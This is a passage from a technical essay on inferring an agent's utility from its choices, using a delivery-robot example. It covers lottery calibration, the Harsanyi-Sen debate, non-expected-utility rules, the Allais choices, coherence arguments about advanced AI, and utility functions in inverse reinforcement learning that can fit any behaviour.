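| 0.5938 | depot | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 0.6094 | road | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |
| 0.6016 | road | 0.5938 to 0.6016 |

The last interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. No other strategy can guarantee a narrower one, because seven binary answers can divide the range into at most 128 pieces. With ten outcomes, eight need calibrating, so this precision takes 56 questions once the observer knows the best and worst outcomes.

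The observer needs far more questions if the questions can't depend on earlier answers. A fixed list needs 127 questions, with evenly spaced chances, to guarantee an interval 1/128 wide. If the chances are drawn at random between 0 and 1, seven questions leave an interval about 0.25 wide on average, and it takes about 255 to bring the average down to 1/128.

Additional choices do not always narrow the range of possible values for u(B). Once the robot has chosen to cross a road with a chance of 0.9, the observer already knows that it will cross at 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so those further choices still show only that u(B) is at most 0.9. The observer can narrow the range by offering lotteries close to the agent's point of indifference. Any finite number of strict choices leaves an interval of some width, but well-chosen lotteries can make it as narrow as the observer likes.

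### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

The value u(B) = 0.6 could mean that the robot wants the depot 60% as much as a delivery, measured from a loss, or it could describe only how the robot trades the depot against gambles. Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction, and some readers believed the new theorem had made that amount measurable. Daniel Ellsberg disagreed in his 1954 paper, *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. The older economists had in mind comparisons of satisfaction, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles, and the two procedures need not give the same numbers. William Baumol similarly argued in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958) that the numbers rank lotteries and don't measure intensities of feeling.

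Others doubted that there was anything else to measure. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) quotes Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Leonard Savage, who warned in 1954 against confusing the new utility with the nearly obsolete riskless kind. But it also cites Wakker, who complicates this separation by observing that game theorists use the same function both to evaluate gambles and as a unit of exchange between players. Wakker considers the second use as open to dispute as applying the function to welfare or to any other decision under certainty.

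We can derive two different scales from the choices of the agent that maximises the expected square root of its return, without appealing to feelings. Its choices between schedules with guaranteed rewards fit a sum of step rewards, and on that scale a return of 4 is four times as far from 0 as a return of 1. On the scale given by its choices between lotteries, a return of 4 is only twice as far from 0 as a return of 1, because the agent is indifferent between a sure return of 1 and an even gamble between 4 and 0. We could say that extra return matters less and less to this agent, or that it values return evenly and dislikes risk, since both descriptions predict the same choices.

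Lottery choices show strength of preference only under an assumption that links the two. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state one in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*: an agent finds an even gamble between x and y at least as good as an even gamble between z and w exactly when its preference for x over z is at least as strong as its preference for w over y. Under this assumption, a robot that picks the depot over an even gamble between a delivery and a loss must prefer the depot to a loss more strongly than it prefers a delivery to the depot. Fleurbaey and Mongin think using this assumption to prove that the utility scale derived from lottery choices agrees with the scale of preference strength begs the question.

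The longest debate on this subject concerns John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of individuals and a social observer satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the observer is indifferent whenever every individual is. He proved that the observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and concluded that society should maximise the sum of welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices under risk and need not measure welfare. Even if utility and welfare rank all certain outcomes the same way, one may be a nonlinear transformation of the other, in which case the sum of utilities does not measure total welfare.

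Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish Sen's objection from a reminder by John Weymark that is more relevant to identification. The axioms describe only an ordering of lotteries, and expected utility is just one way to represent it. We could square the expected utility of every lottery and obtain the same ordering. The depot would have the number 0.36 instead of 0.6, but the robot would make the same choices. (Squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging would change the ordering.) The uniqueness theorem therefore holds only among functions whose expectation represents the preferences. In Baccelli and Mongin's terms, utility is again "relatively cardinal", with the average in place of the sum. But the robot's indifference between the depot and a 60% road, and the rate of exchange of 1.5, are facts about its preferences under any representation, whether or not we also call them facts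 about utility.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's position amounted to camouflage. If a policymaker uses these utilities to represent people's interests, he saw no point in refusing to call them welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply more formally. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities then represents the same ranking. As with the bread, cheese and wine, two sums that represent the same ranking can differ only in zero point and unit if their terms vary freely enough. Each person's welfare must therefore be a positive affine transformation of that person's utility.

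This answers Sen only if a utilitarian accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that critics have challenged those conditions. Their proof also requires at least two people and a ranking based on the sum of those people's welfare, so it gives no reason to read a single robot's u(B) as a strength of preference. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers another reply to Sen, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

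Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is mostly about words. Whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" refers to its side, face or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s, with an agreed order but no agreed scale. On this view, Harsanyi was free to adopt the scale derived from preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility with temperature, which people could only order as hotter or colder until thermometry provided a scale.

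This argument is persuasive when no other scale is available. The square-root agent has two scales, one from riskless schedules and one from lotteries, and its behaviour determines whether they agree. The lottery scale is the right one for predicting its choices between lotteries, but an observer who wants to say how much more the agent wants one thing than another has to give a reason for preferring either scale.

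Neither scale measures how much one agent wants something compared with another agent. Two robots may both be indifferent between the depot and a 60% road, and so have the same utility function once we set their best and worst outcomes to 1 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, of two people with the same preferences, one may find the best option a dream come true and the other merely the best of a bad lot, even though the two would make identical choices between lotteries.

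## How far the result rests on assuming expected utility

The chance of delivery at which the robot switches from the depot to the road equals u(B) only if the robot maximizes expected utility. A robot that handles risk by another rule will also switch at some chance of delivery. An observer who assumes expected utility will treat that chance as u(B), even if it has nothing to do with how good the depot is.

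### A robot that maximises the median

Suppose the robot judges each lottery by its median outcome, which is the one in the middle if we line up 100 imagined trips from worst to best. A road's median outcome is a loss if its chance of delivery is below 50%, and a delivery if the chance is above 50%. The robot ranks the depot between a loss and a delivery, so it chooses the depot over every road below 50% and crosses every road above 50%. It does this whether u(B) is 0.01 or 0.99, so the halving procedure converges to 0.5 in both cases.

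The median is the τ = 0.5 case of a family of rules studied in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010), in which agents rank lotteries by the utility a fixed fraction τ of the way up from the worst result. The robot crosses when p is above 1 − τ, so a robot with τ = 0.1 crosses only when p is above 90%, and the observer would infer u(B) = 0.9. At τ = 0 the robot considers only the worst possible result, and at τ = 1 only the best.

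Observing choices among more gambles would not reveal u(B), because squaring all utilities squares the median utility of every lottery and so leaves the medians in the same order. Manski (1986) pointed out this invariance in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Rostek proves that the agent's full preferences determine τ, and also its beliefs if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, but determine utility only up to an increasing transformation. The agent's choices under risk therefore reveal no more about utility differences than its choices between certain outcomes do.

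Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, study rules that summarise a probability distribution over numbers by a single number. They prove that if applying any continuous increasing function to the numbers transforms the summary by the same function, the rule must be a quantile. Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, had derived the same family using two further assumptions, one of them that a better distribution never gets a lower number.

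An observer can detect that a robot is not averaging. Suppose the robot ranks a late delivery D between A and B. The median robot switches from D to the road at 50%, just as it does from B. Under expected utility, u(D) and u(B) would both be 0.5 and the robot would be indifferent between them, but it always picks D. Even without D, a lottery over all three original outcomes can show that the robot is not averaging. A lottery with a 30% chance of delivery, a 30% chance of the depot and a 40% chance of loss has the depot as its median outcome. The robot prefers it to a road with a 49% chance of delivery, whose median outcome is a loss. Under expected utility with u(B) = 0.5, the robot would choose the road, because the road is worth 0.49 and the lottery 0.45.

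### Weighted probabilities

Rank-dependent utility is a milder departure, because the agent still averages utilities but may distort the probabilities first. Quiggin introduced it in 1982 as "anticipated utility", and *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker 1994) later corrected its axioms. Buchak defends a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the two theories are formally identical, but that Quiggin meant to describe people's choices and Buchak to say which choices are rational. Buchak's version also takes the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs.

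The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For a trip with chance a of delivery, chance b of the depot and otherwise a loss, the value is

r(a + b) · u(B) + r(a) · (1 − u(B)).

With r(q) = q, this is expected utility. With r(q) = q², the agent gives less weight to good results that are merely possible.

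A road has no depot branch, so it is worth r(p). If the robot switches at p = 0.5, then u(B) = r(0.5), which is 0.5 if the robot uses probabilities unchanged and 0.25 if it squares them.

Calibrating more outcomes against the road doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Each calibration yields an equation u(x) = r(p). Let g be any continuous, strictly increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. All these equations still hold if we replace u by g(u) and r by g(r). For example, suppose the robot switches at 0.5 for the depot and at 0.8 for a late delivery. Utilities of 0.5 and 0.8 fit these answers if r(p) = p, and utilities of 0.25 and 0.64 fit them if r(p) = p². If r is unknown, comparing sure outcomes with roads therefore determines only the ranking of the outcomes.

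Buchak illustrates the two readings with Alice and Bob, who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. If his utility is linear in money and r(q) = q², the coin flip is worth $25 to him. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. Even someone who thinks utility only summarises preferences must give up this description of Bob once it predicts a choice he doesn't make.

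### Removing the weights from the calculation

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method, proposed in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), can distinguish u(B) = 0.5 from u(B) = 0.25. The observer compares gambles with other gambles, keeping the chances the same throughout and varying only the prizes.

For the robot, we need two outcomes to use as a measuring rod, both worse than a loss. Let M be minor damage to the robot and H heavier damage. The observer first adjusts the severity of H until the robot is indifferent between these gambles:

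- the depot with probability p, otherwise H
- a loss with probability p, otherwise M

Let w = r(p) be the weight that the robot gives to the better prize. Its indifference means that

w · (u(B) − u(C)) = (1 − w) · (u(M) − u(H)).

The observer now moves both better prizes up, and offers a delivery or H against the depot or M, with the same p. The first of these gambles exceeds the second by

w · (u(A) − u(B)) − (1 − w) · (u(M) − u(H)).

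By the earlier indifference, this equals w times the difference between the gap from B to A and the gap from C to B. If u(B) = 0.5, the gaps are equal and the robot is again indifferent, whatever w is. If u(B) = 0.25, the gap from B to A is three times as large, so the robot picks the gamble between the delivery and H. M and H rank below all the other prizes, so w always goes to the same branch.

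With finely graded outcomes, such as deliveries with different delays, the observer can keep measuring off equal steps of utility. If u(B) = 0.25, going from a loss to a delivery takes four steps, each the size of the step from a loss to the depot. Once the observer knows u(B), the robot's switch at the 50% road gives r(0.5).

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between operations that would leave them different numbers of years to live. The trade-off questions identified a lifespan whose utility was a quarter of the way from that of the shortest to that of the longest. Under expected utility, people should be indifferent between that lifespan and a gamble that gives a 25% chance of the longest and otherwise the shortest. On average they asked for a 53.5% chance. Ordinary calibration would therefore have assigned the lifespan more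 than twice the utility that the trade-off questions gave it. In a similar experiment with money, the average was 35.8%. Wakker and Deneffe attribute these differences to distorted probabilities and to a tendency to pay more attention to probabilities when the answer has to be a probability.

The method fails for a quantile maximiser, whose r jumps from 0 to 1, but the observer gets no number, which is safer than getting a wrong one. Such a robot gives all the weight to one branch of the gamble, so it either ignores the damage or considers only the damage. As a result, no H worse than M makes it indifferent in the first question.

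If r is continuous and strictly increasing, an agent's full preferences do determine utility up to a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this result for Buchak's theory, in which preferences also determine the agent's probabilities and r. The theorem replaces independence with weaker conditions, one of which applies only when the possible events have the same order from worst to best under each option. Cardinal identification therefore doesn't need the full independence axiom, although the simple procedure of reading u(B) off a road does.

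### The Allais choices

Human choices often violate expected utility. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between lotteries over money:

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | $0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 10% | – | 90% |
| L2 | – | 11% | 89% |
| L3 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L4 | – | 100% | – |

Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = k. Under expected utility, the first preference implies that 0.10k > 0.11, so k is above 1.1. The second implies that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10k, so k is below 1.1. No utility function over money fits both choices. An observer who saw only one of them would see no conflict with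 expected utility and would report a range for k that the other choice contradicts.

The pairs differ only in 89% of cases, where L1 and L2 both pay nothing and L3 and L4 both pay $1 million. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both pairs. Rank-dependent utility permits the popular choices. With r(q) = q², L1 beats L2 if 0.01k > 0.0121, and L4 beats L3 if 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01(k − 1). Any k between 1.21 and 2.99 satisfies both conditions. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Some theorists do this for the Allais choices by treating $0 with regret as a different outcome from plain $0.

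Matthew Rabin found a different problem, which arises when an observer extrapolates from small bets to large ones. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, and that each dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. Under expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The reason is that the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did, so on average a dollar in that next $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much. This holds at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar shrinks at least by this factor with every further $110. Let v be the average value of a dollar in the $110 just below the person's current wealth. No gain can then add more than

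110v · (10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 1,100v,

while losing $990 costs at least

110v · (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) ≈ 1,494v.

Few people would turn down such a bet if they could win a billion dollars, so a utility function that fits people's caution about small bets predicts the wrong choice about large ones.

### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

So far the robot has known each road's chance of delivery, but a trained agent has to estimate it. If a robot that maximises expected utility crosses only when the true chance is above 80%, u(B) is 0.8 if its estimates are accurate, but 0.6 if it mistakes an 80% road for a 60% road. A robot that estimates every chance p as p² makes the same choices between depot and road as one that estimates correctly and weights the chance by r(p) = p², so we can't tell from these choices whether a robot is pessimistic about roads or averse to risk.

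Savage showed in 1954 that an observer can recover beliefs and utilities together. The observer first offers bets with the same prizes on different events. If the robot prefers a delivery when it rains and a loss when it's dry to the reverse, it considers rain more likely than dry weather, whatever the value of u(B). If it is indifferent, it gives each a probability of one half. Finer divisions into equally likely events give the observer a scale of known probabilities for measuring the robot's estimate for a road, and then the depot's utility.

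This works only if a delivery is equally good in any weather. If the robot is indifferent between the two bets, it may consider rain and dry weather equally likely and value deliveries the same in both. But it would also be indifferent if it gave rain a probability of 1/3 and valued a delivery twice as much on a wet day, since 1/3 · 2 = 2/3 · 1. If utility can depend on the state of the world, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. Wakker and Deneffe point out that an observer then can't recover the probabilities, although the trade-off method still measures utility differences within one state. For the robot, the method would show how close the depot comes in utility to a delivery on wet days, and separately on dry days.

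Watching the robot learn may not distinguish the candidates either. If dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather, seeing them triples the odds of rain, and so triples the weight of wet-day deliveries relative to dry-day ones for both candidates. They would choose differently only if someone set the robot's belief directly, for instance to a 50% chance of rain. The robot that cares equally about all deliveries would then remain indifferent between the two bets, and the other would prefer the bet on rain.

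Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatised, gives the observer still less. It has no separate list of final outcomes. The agent ranks propositions, and each proposition is a gamble over the ways in which it could be true. Buchak notes that utility is less unique in this theory than in Savage's. To see how, suppose one candidate gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each and has u(B) = 0.5. Another gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and has u(B) = 0.75. They value the propositions as follows:

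| Proposition | u(B) = 0.5 | u(B) = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A or C | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, B or C | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B or C | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The two candidates give the same ranking, including ties. We get the second from the first by multiplying each outcome's probability by u + 0.5 and replacing its utility u with 1.5u/(u + 0.5), which is not an affine function of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's observer could rule out one of the candidates by mixing A and C in any chosen proportion, but in Jeffrey's theory the agent's own beliefs fix the proportions.

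For a trained agent, the trade-off method may be the most practical way to measure utility when the agent's beliefs are unknown. The observer doesn't need to know p, so any uncertain event will do, such as whether a particular road turns out to be clear. But the agent's estimate of p has to stay the same from one question to the next, so the comparison is invalid if the agent revises that estimate after every crossing.

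### Must a capable agent satisfy the axioms?

An observer could ignore medians and distorted weights if every capable agent had to maximise expected utility. The usual argument for this requirement is that agents who don't maximise expected utility can lose things they value for nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. In a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump, the agent will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money.

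This argument is strong when applied to circular preferences. Many writers on AI safety have gone further and appealed to "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

Critics reply that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems describe which preferences fit expected utility, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

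Some readers considered this a quibble about the word "coherence", since all these theorems bear on what makes an agent consistent. One offered a theorem of the kind said to be missing: if an agent names a price for every swap and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, its preferences contain no cycles. But this theorem rules out only cycles, and it assumes complete preferences, since the agent must be able to price every swap.

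Completeness matters because an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. A robot with room for one parcel might have no preference between delivering medicine to one customer and a machine part to another. If it were indifferent, an offer to deliver the medicine ten minutes sooner would make it prefer the medicine. If it still has no preference, although it prefers prompt medicine to late medicine, its preferences are incomplete. Anyone calibrating the depot for such an agent might find that it always crosses above 70%, never crosses below 40% and may do either in between. No single value of u(B) describes the agent, and further questions would not narrow the range.

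The robot can have a gap in its preferences and still avoid a money pump by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the prompt medicine for the machine part, and then the machine part for the late medicine. Its preferences neither require nor rule out either swap, but the two together leave it with something worse than it had. If the robot knows in advance which swaps are coming, and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes it act against a preference.

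The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, rejects policies of this kind. He thinks that unavailable options should not affect whether a choice is rational, and the prompt medicine is no longer available once the robot holds the machine part. The critics answer that the question is what advanced AI systems will do, not what is rational, and that a system with a good memory could easily follow the policy. They concede that such a system would behave as if its preferences were complete after it had turned down enough options, though that might take a very long time. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

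The argument for independence relies on a similar assumption about sequences of choices. Suppose an agent with r(q) = q² and k = 2, which makes the Allais choices, has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. In the other 11% of cases, it will choose between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. Beforehand, it prefers to take the million in those cases, because it prefers L4 to L3. But once it faces the choice, it prefers the gamble, which is worth (10/11)² · 2, or about 1.65, while the million is worth 1. If it foresees this, it will pay a small fee now to remove the gamble. It is then certain to end up with $1 million minus the fee, when it could have had the full million by turning the gamble down. The agent would pay no fee if it planned to turn the gamble down and stuck to that plan, so the argument has to assume that it doesn't.

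Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that incoherent agents waste resources, which creates pressure towards coherence even if no theorem guarantees it. The agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select a better one, or more coherent competitors may displace it. In Grace's example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by giving up everything but the evenings. Someone could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, but if it really wants good memberships and money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

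Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices. According to AI Impacts, an agent that corrects itself has to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to care about, respond to them by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Working out a preference between every pair of options also takes computation, and filling the gaps carelessly can create the cyclic preferences that make an agent exploitable.

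Even a strong pressure against waste might not lead to expected utility. Such pressure could correct the median robot, which is indifferent between a 60% road and a 90% road and so may take the worse one for no reason. But a robot that squares probabilities always prefers the better road, and if it keeps to its plans, it never chooses a dominated strategy. It can therefore keep crossing at 50% with u(B) = 0.25 unless something else, such as training for a high average reward, changes how it weighs the odds.

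## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A robot that squares probabilities violates expected utility if its outcomes are described only as a delivery, a depot drop or a loss. If the descriptions also include what the robot did and what it turned down, some utility function makes all of its choices optimal. The same is true of any other agent.

### A constant function and a copying function

The simplest way to fit any behaviour is to give every outcome the same utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, so all of them are optimal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met this problem early, when they were looking for a reward function that makes an expert's actions optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere always does this.

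Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the agent's expected return from state s if it follows the policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the average V of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other. If the reward is a constant c, then V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, where γ is the discount factor, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, preferring those that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, which excludes the constant function.

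Behaviour alone can't rule out a constant utility function. Even a robot that pays for the option it takes could have one, because it would then be indifferent to losing the money.

A constant utility function predicts nothing, but in 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a utility function that singles out the agent's actual behaviour. This function, which I will call the copying function, gives 1 to an action if the agent's policy takes that action after the given history, and 0 otherwise. Shah used it to argue that a proof that advanced AI will maximise expected utility would not show that it will pursue goals, since a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility for some function. AI Impacts accepts this as a point of logic.

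### Why no lottery refutes the copying function

Let π be a policy that picks one action after every possible history. Let an outcome be a complete history, including the agent's actions. Let its utility be 1 if every action in it is the one π picks, and 0 otherwise.

Under any transition probabilities, an agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 with certainty, because each of its actions matches π whatever states it reaches. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that it never departs from π. This is at most 1, so π is optimal, and any policy with a positive probability of departing from π is worse.

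The proof holds for all transition probabilities, so an observer gains nothing by making the environment random or changing the odds. Suppose the robot meets a 60% road and crosses. The copying function gives this history a utility of 1 whether the parcel arrives or goes missing. Both outcomes are equally good, so there is no risk for the robot to like or dislike. The same function fits the robot that judges roads by their median outcome and, if we treat accepting a lottery as an action, the popular Allais choices.

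Shah's version adds up a reward of 1 for each step that matches the policy, but the policy may not maximise this total when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to end its shift immediately, which earns 1. If the robot makes an extra trip instead, it earns 0 for that step, but it may then earn a higher total by following its policy on several later steps, each worth 1. We can fix this by giving a reward of −1 for each departure and 0 for each match. Following the policy then earns 0, the highest possible total.

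*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in every environment, any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward function on states and actions. If the policy is deterministic, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. If it randomises, any policy that chooses among the same actions in each state is also optimal, whatever probabilities it gives them.

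The same paper shows that rewards restrict an agent's ranking of all its policies, though not its choice of the best one. In one small environment, four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Fixing the order of one pair leaves 12 orderings, and reward functions can represent only six of those.

### What is left of the theorem

Shah suggests thinking of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, but if an agent satisfies the axioms, we can predict its choice between any two lotteries from ten numbers. The copying function gives no such compact description, because a road with a new chance of delivery creates new histories, and we can't know their utilities until we have seen what the robot does.

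He also points out that the theorem has almost no content in a deterministic world. If the agent can foresee what each action leads to, it never faces a lottery, and the axioms require only that it rank outcomes consistently. It is hard to show that an agent violates even this requirement if outcomes are whole histories, because an observer sees only the history that happened and can always rank it first. Shah concludes that the theorem can't be what makes advanced AI dangerous. If a powerful system is dangerous in an uncertain world, it should also be dangerous in a world it can predict perfectly, where the theorem implies almost nothing.

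### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers had discussed the same problem decades earlier, without mentioning policies or rewards. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice's preferences seem circular because he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home.

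Maurice replies that staying at home is not the same outcome in both cases. If the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home is cowardly, and if the alternative is Rome, it isn't. With two outcomes in place of one, his ranking is consistent:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

This may be a fair account of Maurice, but anyone can use the same device. If every outcome includes a list of the rejected options, no outcome appears on two different menus, and no two choices can contradict each other. Broome worries that transitivity then forbids nothing, which Mamou calls the "emptiness problem". James Dreier similarly concluded in *Rational preference* (1996) that behaviour can never reveal intransitive preferences, because the alternatives someone faces on different occasions are never exactly the same.

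The trick also works for an agent that picks one option from a large menu and another from a smaller menu that still contains the first. In an example by Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the small slice when only the small and middle ones are left. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices, but a ranking that puts "the second-largest slice on offer" first does.

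### The Allais choices again

We can treat the Allais choices the same way. An agent that gambles and loses when it could have had $1 million for certain ends up with "nothing after refusing a sure million". Let z be the utility of this outcome, and keep u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = k. The new outcome replaces $0 only in L3, the lottery that competes with the sure million. The popular choices now require

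0.10k > 0.11 and 1 > 0.10k + 0.89 + 0.01z.

The first inequality holds if k is above 1.1, and the second holds if z is below 11 − 10k. For example, with k = 2 and z = −10, L3 is worth 0.99 and the sure million is worth 1, so the violation disappears.

The redescription also removes most of what the choices revealed about money, since any k above 1.1 fits as long as z is low enough. It would have fitted the opposite choices too, which violate independence in the other direction. With k = 1.05 and z = 0.6, the agent prefers the 11% chance of $1 million in the first pair and the gamble in the second, and we would conclude that the agent takes some pride in having refused the million.

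Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this treatment of the Allais choices back to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without endorsing it and complained that zero was then no longer the same as zero. They argue that the redescription makes the axiom hold vacuously, since the two pairs of lotteries no longer share the outcomes that the axiom compares. They also try to turn the redescription into a proper theory using existing models of regret and disappointment, but the result either preserves the axiom or reproduces the Allais choices, never both.

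A feeling such as regret may not be enough to account for the Allais choices. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describe a case in which the draw takes place after the agent's death and the money goes to the agent's children, who never learn about the choice. Nobody would feel regret, but an agent who dislikes risk might still make the Allais choices. The notes therefore add "incurred avoidable risk" to the outcome. This describes the agent's choice rather than anything that happens to the agent afterwards, which brings us much closer to the copying function.

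Buchak disputes that redescription always works. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she argues against Pettigrew that expected utility theory can't capture the preferences of agents who follow her risk-weighted rule.

### How fine descriptions break the measurement

The depot calibration placed u(B) within an interval of 0.008 after seven questions because every question involved the same three outcomes. If the robot may care about which road it took or turned down, a loss on a 60% road is a different outcome from a loss on a 70% road, and "the depot instead of a 60% road" is different from "the depot instead of a 70% road". The seven questions then involve 21 outcomes, none shared between questions. Every pattern of answers therefore fits some utility function, and the first seven answers don't constrain the eighth.

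New lotteries over these 21 outcomes might reconnect the questions, but some of those lotteries can't exist. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why with an example from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly, because a coin toss is fair. If fairness matters to her, her outcomes include "Abbie gets the treat without a coin toss" and "Ben gets the treat without a coin toss". To measure her utilities, we would have to offer a lottery between the two, but a lottery can't produce an outcome that is described as not coming about by chance. The mother can hardly have preferences about such a lottery, so completeness, or else most of the other axioms, becomes implausible.

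The notes suggest replacing lotteries with the propositions of Jeffrey's theory. "Abbie gets it without a toss, or Ben does" is a consistent proposition, and the mother can have an attitude to it. But preferences among such propositions determine less of the utility function and are further removed from any choice an observer can see her make.

Describing outcomes however we like adds some silly utility functions to the feasible set. It also removes the comparisons that let us measure the sensible ones, which I think is the most serious consequence for identification.

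### Restricting what utility may depend on

The theory rules out some behaviour again if the observer limits what the utility function may depend on. The table lists five classes of utility functions and, for each, a strict preference that an agent maximising the expected value of such a function cannot have. For the two classes of rewards, the task continues indefinitely and future rewards are discounted.

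| Utility may depend on | Strict preference it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| Whole histories, including actions | None |
| Histories of states | The left button over the right one, when both have exactly the same effects |
| A sum of rewards on states and actions | The road on odd trips and the depot on even ones, when the state doesn't show the trip number |
| A sum of rewards on states only | The depot over the customer when coming from the north gate, and the reverse from the south gate |
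| Final outcomes only | The route through the park over the direct route, when both end the same way with the same probabilities |

The copying function belongs to the first class. It can assign higher utility to pressing the left button, regardless of the states that follow, so it can represent a preference for that button. A utility function over histories of states can't represent this preference, because both buttons produce the same states with the same probabilities.

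Rewards on states and actions can favour the left button, but they can't depend on what happened earlier. In an endless discounted task with such rewards, the best action in a given state depends only on that state. A robot that alternates between the road and the depot may be indifferent between them, but it can't strictly prefer each in turn. A function over histories of states can give it that strict preference, so neither class contains the other.

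Rewards on states only exclude both kinds of preference, and more. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the reason from the value of taking action a in state s,

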